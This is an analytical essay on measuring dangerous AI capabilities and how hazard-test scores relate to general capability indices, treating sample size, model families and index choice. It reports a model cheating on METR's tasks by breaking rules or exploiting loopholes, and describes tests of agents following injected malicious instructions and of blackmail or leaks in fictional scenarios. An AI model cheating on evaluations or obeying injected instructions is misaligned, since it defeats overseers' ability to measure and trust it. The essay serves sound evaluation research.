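A model can score near the ceiling on short challenges and still struggle with a simulated network. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench with little compute, but no model in AISI's tests completed the simulated network The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

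Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of completing 32 steps is:

$$P_{32}=p^{32}$$

A model that succeeds at 90% of single steps completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. The completion rate rises to 38% for a model that succeeds at 97% of steps and to 72% at 99%. A seven-point lead on single steps, which would look small on a test of short challenges, becomes a lead of about 34 points on the full attack.

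Models can also retry a failed step. If a second try were independent of the first, a model with a 90% success rate per try would complete each step 99% of the time with one retry, and its chance of completing the attack would rise from 3% to 72%. The real gain would be smaller because failures tend to repeat, but persistence and a large token budget can still matter as much on a long task as skill at the individual steps.

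The relation between short-task scores and long-task scores is therefore likely to be a steep curve. If a model's general index rises in line with its success on single steps, the rate at which models complete the full attack will stay near zero for most of the panel and then rise sharply among the strongest models. The rank order could be the same on both tests, so the Spearman correlation could stay high while the Pearson correlation fell. A forecast based on the question set or the short challenges would miss the sudden rise. Testers can reduce this effect by recording how many steps a model completes, as Hong and colleagues did for their participants.

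Skill shown in a simulation probably carries over to real conditions more easily in hacking than in biology. A model would type the same commands into a real network as into a simulated one, but a person with a correct protocol still has to keep the cells alive. A score from a long simulated cyberattack is therefore better evidence of real hacking ability than a score on virology questions is of laboratory ability. However, a real network may have staff watching for intruders, which a simulation can leave out.

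### What a high score on a biology test implies

In June 2025, Ho and Berg argued in a review for Epoch AI that the biology tests AI companies rely on do not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Like Li and colleagues on WMDP, they treat a low benchmark score as reassuring but call a high one "highly ambiguous", because benchmarks leave out much of the real work. The argument mattered because question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

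They discuss two gaps in particular. Written tests rarely measure the physical skill that people acquire by practice, and they barely touch on the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. (A low score is reassuring only if the model wasn't refusing and the testers tried hard enough, so that half of the argument has its own conditions.)

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since the company's tests could not rule out that the model could seriously help an amateur. They also gave the virology questions special weight, because models had beaten experts on know-how that textbooks don't contain.

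A stronger version of that reply is based on how long different skills take to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner needs weeks without supervision to learn manual techniques such as measuring small volumes, but years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual covers. If models can supply some of that diagnosis, a high troubleshooting score is a warning that they can help with the scarcer skill, and physical inexperience offers less protection than people assume.

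The laboratory trial supports only part of this. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, which fits the view that basic technique is within reach. But fewer than 7% of either group completed all three core tasks, even though the trial provided the materials and the laboratory. Neither of Ho and Berg's gaps is much of an obstacle for someone who already works in a laboratory and can tell good advice from bad. Strong troubleshooting scores are therefore more reason to worry about people with some training than about complete beginners.

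### How far a recall-based correlation carries over

A correlation between recalled facts and general capability puts limits on the correlation between task skill and general capability, but they are wide. Let *K* be the knowledge-recall score, *G* the general index and *T* the task score. For any panel of models that has all three:

$$r_{KG}\,r_{KT}-\sqrt{(1-r_{KG}^2)(1-r_{KT}^2)}\;\le\;r_{TG}\;\le\;r_{KG}\,r_{KT}+\sqrt{(1-r_{KG}^2)(1-r_{KT}^2)}$$

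The same limits apply to rank correlations. With Ren and colleagues' figure of 0.875 for WMDP biology and the capabilities score, they work out as follows:

| Correlation between recall and task skill | Possible correlation between task skill and the general index |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 to 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 to 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.86 |
| 0.3 | −0.20 to 0.72 |

If recall and task skill correlate at less than about 0.48, task skill may not rise with general capability, even when recall and general capability correlate at 0.875.

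Nobody has measured that middle correlation for hazardous biology on a large panel. It is probably high in a panel spanning very weak to very strong models, because weak models fail at everything. Among frontier models it could be much lower, and the ABC-Bench scores are weak evidence that it is. The 2024 result therefore makes it likely that skill at hazardous tasks rises with general capability over a wide range, but it can't be used to determine how steeply, or which of two leading models is better at those tasks.

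A researcher could narrow the limits by giving the same models both a recall test and a set of agent tasks. The models would need to cover the whole range of ability and be tested without refusals. Until someone does this, a correlation based on WMDP is best described as one between hazardous knowledge and general capability.

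## The choice of general capability index

A hazard test's correlation with "general capability" depends on which measure of capability a researcher chooses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, with the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, which implies a correlation of about 0.92. Even so, a hazard test that correlated at 0.875 with one of these measures could correlate at anything from 0.62 to 0.99 with the other.

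Ren and colleagues accept that their correlations depend on the capability benchmarks and the models they chose. They don't claim that the same values will hold for stronger models or for models with new kinds of safety training.

### Seven possible indices

| Index | What it weights | Which models it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | One set of questions in one format | Any model with a score | Saturates, and may share a subject or format with the hazard test |
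| Average | Each benchmark equally | Models that took every test | Misranks models when scores are missing |
| First principal component | Most heavily, the benchmarks that best reflect the panel's main trend | Models that took every test, unless someone estimates the gaps | Changes when the panel changes |
| ECI | Most heavily, the benchmarks that say most about each model's level | 264 models | Combines scores from different test set-ups |
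| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Benchmarks the company selects, including science exams | Models the company tests | Refusals and fallbacks can affect the score |
| METR's time horizon | Software tasks, by how long people need for them | Mostly models near the frontier at release | Very imprecise for the strongest models |
| Training compute | No test results | Models with known or estimated compute | Misses better training methods |

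A single benchmark is the easiest index to obtain, but it can rank models differently than a broader index would. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, GPQA correlated with the twelve-benchmark capabilities score at 77.7%, so using GPQA alone would change the order of some models.

An average of several benchmarks covers more than a single benchmark, but averages are comparable only if every model took the same tests. In a set of three mathematics benchmarks published by Epoch AI, GPT-4 has scores on two, 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which average 46.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has only a GSM8K score, 91%. Averaging the available scores would put Qwen far ahead, although its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is about six points lower than GPT-4's.

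The principal component that Ren and colleagues used is usually close to an average of standardised scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* computes such a component from the data behind the ECI, and its twelve heaviest weights range only from 0.19 to 0.30. When the weights are this even, the choice of benchmarks matters more than the method of combining them.

The Artificial Analysis index has the advantage that one company tests the models, whereas the ECI also uses scores from developers and other organisations. But its coverage is narrower. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, could apply the index to only 55% of its 18,574 papers. Two main results kept the same direction when this index replaced the ECI. However, two indices can produce results in the same direction and still give quite different residuals.

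Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, these weight capabilities by how often real tasks in each field require them. A healthcare index would be a poor measure of general capability to correlate with a biology hazard test because the two share so much subject matter.

### How the ECI joins different tests

The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. The method estimates exam difficulty and student ability together, so a score on a hard exam counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch applies it to whole benchmarks, using the logistic curve given earlier for joining easy and hard tests. A model whose ability *C* (its ECI) equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%, and the slope α determines how quickly scores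 rise around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty much better, while WeirdML distinguishes models over a wider range.

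Two models don't need to have taken the same test if a third model links their results. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Easy test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Not taken |
| Bridge | 95 | 10 |
| B | Not taken | 30 |

Rearranging the curve gives the distance between a model's ability and a test's difficulty:

$$C_m-D_b=\frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

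The bridge model is 29.4 points above the easy test's difficulty and 22.0 below the hard test's, so the hard test is 51.4 points harder. Model A is 13.9 points above the easy test. Model B is 8.5 below the hard test, which puts it 42.9 above the easy test. B is therefore about 29 points more capable than A.

The estimated gap between A and B depends heavily on the bridge's scores. If the bridge had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the estimated gap would be 34 points. Real fits reduce the dependence on any one bridge by using many. In Epoch's set of three mathematics benchmarks, five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and other benchmarks provide further links.

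The table of model scores on benchmarks is mostly empty. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible combinations. The ECI has since grown to 59 benchmarks. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing and known errors in the questions.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the ECI uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. The index may therefore combine results from several settings, and a hazard score from a single weak setting would look too low beside it. The choice of setting can make a substantial difference. In the older data that Epoch published with separate entries for each setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it.

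Researchers also need to record when they downloaded the scores. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but according to its *FAQ*, other models' scores can change when new results enter the fit, even if nobody has retested those models. Researchers also can't add scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. According to an online reference page, *Epoch AI*, that version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and has too few links to the public data for the two scales to match.

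### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b\log_2 t \qquad\qquad H_{50}=2^{a/b}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. If *a* is 4.2 and *b* is 0.6, the model's 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

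Time horizons in hours are easier to interpret than ECI points, but equal ratios of hours may not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

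The logarithm of METR's time horizon may work well as a measure of software ability in a correlation, even where the number of hours is misleading. On a logarithmic scale, METR's original estimates almost coincide with ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian derived from the same tasks without expressing ability in human time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can do inside AI companies. If he is right, that undermines forecasts stated in hours, but it doesn't by itself change the order of the models on a plot.

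Time-horizon estimates are least reliable for the strongest models. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

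GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem by cheating, which here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. R&D World reports three estimates of its horizon:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 |
| Left out | 71 (interval 13 to 11,400) |
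| As successes | Over 270 |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts discards data from some of the most informative tasks.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. When Epoch launched the ECI, it roughly equated each doubling with five points, so changing only the scoring rule moves Sol by about 23 ECI points. That is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If hazard scores rose by three points with each doubling, Sol's predicted hazard score would change by about 14 points, and its residual could change from clearly positive to clearly negative.

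METR has since updated its methods in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Longer tasks should help distinguish the strongest models from each other. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not rise with human completion time in the same way on new tasks, so researchers will have to check the scale again.

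The horizon also measures mainly software work, so it is a more natural comparison for hacking than for biology. METR (2026) found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Training compute

Training compute is the only index in the table that refusals, scaffolds and shared questions can't distort, but it doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a new model would match a two-year-old one trained with 36 times as much compute. If both were plotted by training compute, the newer model would seem to have unusually high hazardous ability for its compute.

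The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it is based on three families of Llama models, with results ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. Correcting compute for a model's age is therefore risky. Staff at Epoch AI also note that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Compute is most useful for comparing models within a family trained the same way, where differences in method matter least.

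### Questions that count on both axes

When a hazard test is also part of the index, the inflation of its correlation depends on how many benchmarks the index contains and how closely they correlate. Suppose an index averages *k* standardised benchmarks, each pair correlates at *c*, and one of them is the hazard test. The hazard test's correlations with the full index and with the remaining *k* − 1 benchmarks are:

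$$r_{\text{included}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{left out}}=c\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{1+(k-2)c}}$$

| Benchmarks in the index | Included, *c* = 0.73 | Left out, *c* = 0.73 | Included, *c* = 0.30 | Left out, *c* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 59 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. With correlations that high, overlap between the index and the hazard evaluation adds little to their correlation unless the index contains very few benchmarks. Overlap matters more when benchmarks are less correlated, as they may be among models of similar strength.

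Epoch also found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and its component benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Overlap does not account for the whole increase from 0.73 to 0.90. In the row for seven benchmarks, the correlation is already 0.83 when the hazard test is left out, because averaging several benchmarks reduces noise.

Two of the ECI's 59 tests, Cybench and ExploitBench, are security tests. No model's score depends on all 59. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, a model had about seven scores on average. If one of those seven is Cybench, that test could have a large effect on the model's index.

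Overlap between the capability index and the hazard evaluation also makes unusual models look more ordinary. Suppose a model scores 14 points higher on a hacking test than its other abilities would predict, and the test makes up a seventh of the capability index. The index rises by 2 points. With a regression slope of 0.7, the predicted hazard score rises by 1.4 points, so the residual shrinks from 14 to 12.6 and the correlation looks stronger.

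A researcher can test for overlap by recalculating the index for every model without the biology, chemistry or security benchmarks and computing the correlation again. The correlation may drop even without overlap, because an index with fewer benchmarks is noisier and narrower. For comparison, the researcher can remove several different sets of unrelated benchmarks, each the same size as the original set. If removing two security benchmarks lowers the correlation by 0.10 and removing two unrelated ones usually lowers it by 0.02, overlap probably explains most of the difference.

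Some broad capability tests include subjects that hazard evaluations also cover. MMLU has sections on virology and computer security, and GPQA covers biology and chemistry as well as physics. Ren and colleagues' index includes MMLU and MedQA, so leaving those two out would be a useful check on their biology result.

The ECI uses one average score per benchmark, so a researcher can drop GPQA entirely but needs question-by-question results to drop only its biology questions. *Messier* (2026) instead fits a simpler form of item response theory to individual agent tasks, and reports that the resulting order of 74 models agrees with the ECI's. With task-level results like these, a researcher could remove only the security tasks.

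### The second component

A single number can't show where a model is strong and where it is weak. Epoch measured how much this matters with a principal-component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores and estimating missing scores from those of similar models. The first component, on which every listed benchmark had a positive weight, captured about half of the variance.

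Epoch compared the second component with components from random data, and the result was borderline. The component's largest positive weights were on agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer. It had negative weights on two visual tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

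Epoch called this component "Claudiness". The pattern comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't establish that current Claude models are weak at mathematics or vision. Filling in missing scores may also have made the models look more alike than they are. But Ho and colleagues found something similar in a separate analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a visual test, while Gemini models did better.

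### False hazard residuals

These profiles can produce hazard residuals unrelated to hazardous training or safeguards. Suppose two models in the invented panel of eight both have an index of 6. One has an ability of 7.5 in agentic tasks and 4.5 in mathematics and vision, while the other has the reverse. If the hacking score depends on agentic ability and rises by 6.7 points per unit, the first model will score 10 points above the line and the second 10 points below it.

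Both models hack exactly as well as their agentic ability predicts, but a reader might conclude that the first developer had trained its model to hack, or that the second had made its model safer. If every model from one company has the same profile, the error will also look like company policy.

A researcher could add the second component, *S*, to the regression:

$$h_i=\beta_0+\beta_1C_i+\beta_2S_i+e_i$$

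This adjustment removes the part of the residual that comes from the profile. But if *S* mainly separates Claude models from the rest, it may also remove a real effect of Anthropic's safety training. An index of harmless agent tasks would be a better control because it measures the relevant skill directly.

Even ordinary benchmarks have sizeable residuals. On average, Ho and colleagues' model explained 71% of the variance in benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% in those with more than 40. A hazard residual should therefore stand out from the same model's residuals on harmless tests before anyone treats it as evidence about safety.

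Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The Cyber ECI adds 34 security benchmarks to the general data. If a model's Cyber ECI is 160 and its general ECI is 155, it performs on security tests like a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The five-point gap is a kind of hazard residual. Comparing the Cyber ECI with the software index would also help show whether the model is good at hacking specifically or at software in general.

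The domain indices can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability, because Epoch scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. A researcher would therefore learn almost nothing from the long-run slope of the Cyber ECI plotted against the general ECI.

### One ability or many

A strong first component doesn't explain why scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They suggest that models may share some underlying efficiency in solving problems, but leave open whether the tests measure intelligence or learned expertise.

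Epoch's analysis describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all.

Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Neither is conclusive, since specialised training in one field might improve performance in others.

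If one ability drives most scores, hazard scores should keep rising with the index even when no developer tries to raise them. A large residual would then need a specific explanation, such as refusals, removed knowledge or a poor scaffold. If developers improve many abilities separately, residuals are normal and partly reflect what each developer chose to train. The correlation could then weaken as soon as developers chose differently, and a developer might be able to leave out a hazardous skill without weakening the others much.

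Epoch proposes testing the two views by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for still correlate with general capability. Hazard tests are plausible candidates because developers have little reason to train models to make weapons, but ordinary biology and programming data cover much of the same material, and outsiders don't know what the training data contained. A high correlation between hazard scores and general capability is therefore compatible with both views.

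The answer may also differ by type of hazard test. The data-filtering experiments showed that a small model could lose hazardous facts with little loss of general ability, which suggests that recalled facts are fairly separable from it. The ability to plan and fix errors is useful in almost any long task, so it would probably be harder to remove from hacking alone.

### Choosing an index by purpose

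An index used for forecasting should cover several years, and researchers should be able to forecast the index itself. The ECI fits best among these candidates, provided all its values come from the same download. Training compute is an alternative for a planned model whose developer will use nearly the same methods as for earlier models.

To find models with unusual hazardous ability, the researcher needs an index that requires the same ordinary skills as the hazard test. For hacking, that means software tasks unrelated to security, run in the same scaffold. For WMDP biology, it means multiple-choice questions on other academic subjects. Matching the format makes residuals easier to interpret, but it can also inflate the correlation.

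A broad index with varied formats, again without items from the hazard's own field, is better for measuring how closely hazardous ability follows general ability. If the panel consists of open models that were all tested on the same benchmarks, an average or a principal component of their scores is enough. The ECI is more suitable when many scores are missing. METR's time horizon works as a second index for hacking tests, but only for models within the range its tasks can measure.

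The researcher should choose the main index before seeing the hazard scores, then repeat the analysis with an index built from different benchmarks. If a model's residual changes sign between the two indices, the data don't show that the model is unusually dangerous or safe for its general capability.

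## Small panels of related models

Whichever index a researcher chooses, the correlation comes from a few dozen models at most, and many of them are closely related. A developer often builds several models from one base model, trains them on similar data and applies one safety policy to all of them. Newer models are also better at nearly everything. Twenty such models therefore provide less evidence than twenty unrelated ones would, and the correlation can depend heavily on which models the researcher includes.

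### How many independent models a panel contains

*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, covers 13 models from four families: Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM. About 79% of the variance in ability lay between families (interval 71% to 87%), so two models from the same family were much more alike in ability than two from different families. *PhyloLM* (2024) similarly found that, among older open models, a measure of how closely models are related predicted about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores.

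Statisticians express the lost information as an effective sample size. For a correlation, a rough version is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c_g\,c_h}$$

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number in each family, and *c* is the share of variance that lies between families, for the index (*g*) and the hazard score (*h*). Suppose a panel has five families of four models and both shares are 0.8. The 20 models are then equivalent to about 7 independent ones. If the index and hazard score have a correlation of 0.70, the usual 95% interval, which treats all 20 models as independent, runs from 0.37 to 0.87. With the effective sample of about 7, it runs from −0.13 to 0.95.

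Testing more models from the same families barely helps. Another 20 models from those five families would raise the effective sample size only from 6.8 to 7.3, while 20 models from five new families would raise it to 13.7. This seriously limits research on frontier models, because few developers make them.

### Different trends within and between developers

In this invented panel, three developers have each released three models:

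| Developer | General index | Hazard scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 34, 32, 30 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 54, 52, 50 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 74, 72, 70 |

Across all nine models, the Pearson correlation is 0.91, the Spearman correlation is 0.80, and the hazard score rises by 5.8 points per index unit. But among each developer's own models, the correlation is −1 and the score falls by 2 points per unit. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, could happen if every developer removed slightly more of the hazardous material from each new model's training data, but the developers with the strongest models had started with much higher hazard scores.

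If Developer C's next model has an index of 10, the line through all nine models predicts a hazard score of 81%, while C's own trend predicts 68%. Conversely, hazard scores could rise steeply within each developer but hardly at all across the panel if the developers with the strongest models also had the strictest safeguards.

To isolate the trend within developers, a researcher can subtract each developer's average from its models' scores on both axes before computing the correlation. A hierarchical regression, which gives each family its own baseline and slope, is more flexible. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of language models' multilingual knowledge, uses one to relate accuracy to model size. According to the paper, a regression without these terms would treat related results as independent and produce intervals that are too narrow.

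A hierarchical regression can't make up for having few models per family. Linguists have the same difficulty, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) found a clearly positive correlation between two features of grammar across language families, but its estimate within families was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. A hazard panel with three or four models per developer will usually be just as uninformative about the trend within developers.

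### Two scores that rise with time

If two scores are linked only because both rise with release date *t*, their expected correlation is the product of their correlations with the date:

$$r_{gh}=r_{gt}\,r_{ht}$$

If each correlates with release date at 0.90, they will correlate with each other at 0.81.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how closely general ability correlates with release date across 96 model configurations. The configurations came from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Release date explained about half of the variance in the main factor behind the scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.71. If scores on a hazard test also had a correlation of 0.71 with release date, the date alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the hazard test and general ability.

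Partial rank correlation, which Wang and colleagues used to adjust for academic knowledge, can also remove a time trend. The researcher predicts the index ranks and the hazard ranks from the release-date ranks, then correlates the two sets of residuals. A shortcut gives the same result when all three correlations are between ranks:

$$r_{gh\cdot t}=\frac{r_{gh}-r_{gt}\,r_{ht}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gt}^2)(1-r_{ht}^2)}}$$

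Suppose the hazard score and the index correlate at 0.875, the figure Ren and colleagues found for WMDP biology, and each correlates with release date at 0.85. Controlling for release date, the partial correlation is 0.55. More capable models would still tend to have higher hazard scores than others of the same age, but the correlation would be much weaker than 0.875 suggests.

When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be zero. The drop grew to 24.1 points when Zhu merged different settings of the same base model, which left 89 models. Counting near-duplicates as separate models can therefore change a result considerably.

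Adjusting for date also removes the effect of real progress, because later models have better data and training methods. A researcher who wants to forecast next year's hazard scores should therefore leave the trend in. To find out whether hazardous and general ability are linked apart from progress over time, the researcher can adjust for date or compare models released at about the same time, as Zhu advises.

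### Narrow panels

Models released at about the same time also tend to have similar abilities, and a narrow range of ability lowers the correlation. Let *u* be the standard deviation of the index in the narrow panel divided by its standard deviation in the full panel. If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the correlation becomes:

$$r_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

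A correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.72 when the spread in the models' general capability is halved, and to 0.46 when it is cut to a quarter, even though the link between the two abilities stays the same.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own benchmark correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank these models in much the same order. The Fiction.liveBench benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests. In an extreme case from *The Price of Intelligence*, the correlation between accuracy on one benchmark and estimated capability was only 0.21 within a narrow band of ability.

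The selection of models for a panel can reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 that over-represents well-known models. The paper attributes the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. But after adjusting for size, the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset and +0.32 in the larger panel. Something else about the 188 models must matter, such as how their developers trained them. Partial correlation can adjust for such differences only if researchers measure them.

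### The 2026 audit of agent-safety tests

Wang and colleagues reported how their correlations changed as they added models. They studied agent-safety tests rather than hazardous knowledge, so the lesson for hazard research is statistical.

Their main panel had up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations. Six came from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, and the rest from the other five. They ran four safety tests with the official code and scoring, although one of the tests covered only five models. They also gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, instead of using scores that developers had published. The choice of scores made a difference in an exploratory analysis of the main component behind five of the tests, where MMLU's loading was 0.42 with the published scores and 0.74 with the new ones.

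| Correlation | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising safe records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| Recognising safe records on R-Judge and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| General capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

The correlation of −0.64 looked like a trade-off: models that were better at recognising safe behaviour were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation disappeared with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5. Seven unrelated models with no true correlation would produce one that strong about 27% of the time, so the original result was already weak evidence.

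The +0.02 isn't stable either. Leaving out one organisation at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39. This instability comes mostly from the choice of models. Too few questions are an unlikely explanation, because the models ranked almost identically on the two halves of each of these tests.

For the comparison with blackmail and leaks, Wang and colleagues added models in two stages. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six new models and +0.01 among the next 13. Before collecting the second group, they predicted that the correlation across all the models would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, and it was −0.16. But the interval for the change from the original panel is −0.25 to +0.78, so the correlation may have weakened by chance. They planned each stage after seeing earlier results and have no independent timestamp for their predictions, so they call all their analyses exploratory.

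The pooled correlation of −0.16 also masks large differences between developers. The correlation was +0.59 among eight OpenAI models and +0.71 among five Anthropic models, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. With so few models, none of these figures is reliable on its own. Four models would produce exactly −1.00 by chance one time in 24. Still, the differences are a reason not to assume that the pooled correlation applies to any one developer.

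Wang and colleagues also tested how much missing data could affect their results. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, the share of usable responses ranged from 38.7% to 100% and was higher for more capable models. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the attack in 31.9% of its usable responses. Counting either none or all of its unusable responses as resistance gives bounds of 12.3% and 73.7%. Using these bounds changed the size of the adjusted correlations but not the conclusions.

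### Leaving out and resampling developers

Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a result depends on a single company. When Wang and colleagues did this, the correlation of 0.71 between R-Judge balanced accuracy and MMLU stayed between 0.66 and 0.82, so no single company was responsible for it. This is similar to checking the influence of one treated model, but it removes all the models that share a policy. It can miss a problem that two developers share, because one of them always remains in the panel.

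Resampling by developer gives an interval for the correlation. Resampling individual models would treat related models as independent. The researcher draws developers at random, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the original, so some developers appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a developer is drawn, all its models are included. The researcher computes the correlation, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

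The strongest adjusted correlation in the audit was between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks, at +0.72 across 19 models. Resampling by organisation gives an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, while a standard formula that treats the models as independent gives roughly 0.38 to 0.89. The correlation is probably positive, but it could be weak. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and the interval would include zero if both had scored as very safe.

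With few developers, this interval is unreliable. Four families allow only 35 different resamples, and some of those contain only one family. A researcher with four families should report the result with each family left out in turn and avoid claiming a precise interval.

### Rerunning the analysis under every defensible choice

A researcher also has to choose which version of each model to plot, how to count refusals and which index to use. *IPMAN* (2026) describes multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016. In this method, the researcher runs the same test under every combination of choices they can justify. For a study of hazardous knowledge, the choices might be two versions (deployed or helpful-only), three refusal rules (the corrected score and the two bounds), three indices, and a panel with or without unlearned and filtered models. These would produce 36 correlations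 (2 × 3 × 3 × 2).

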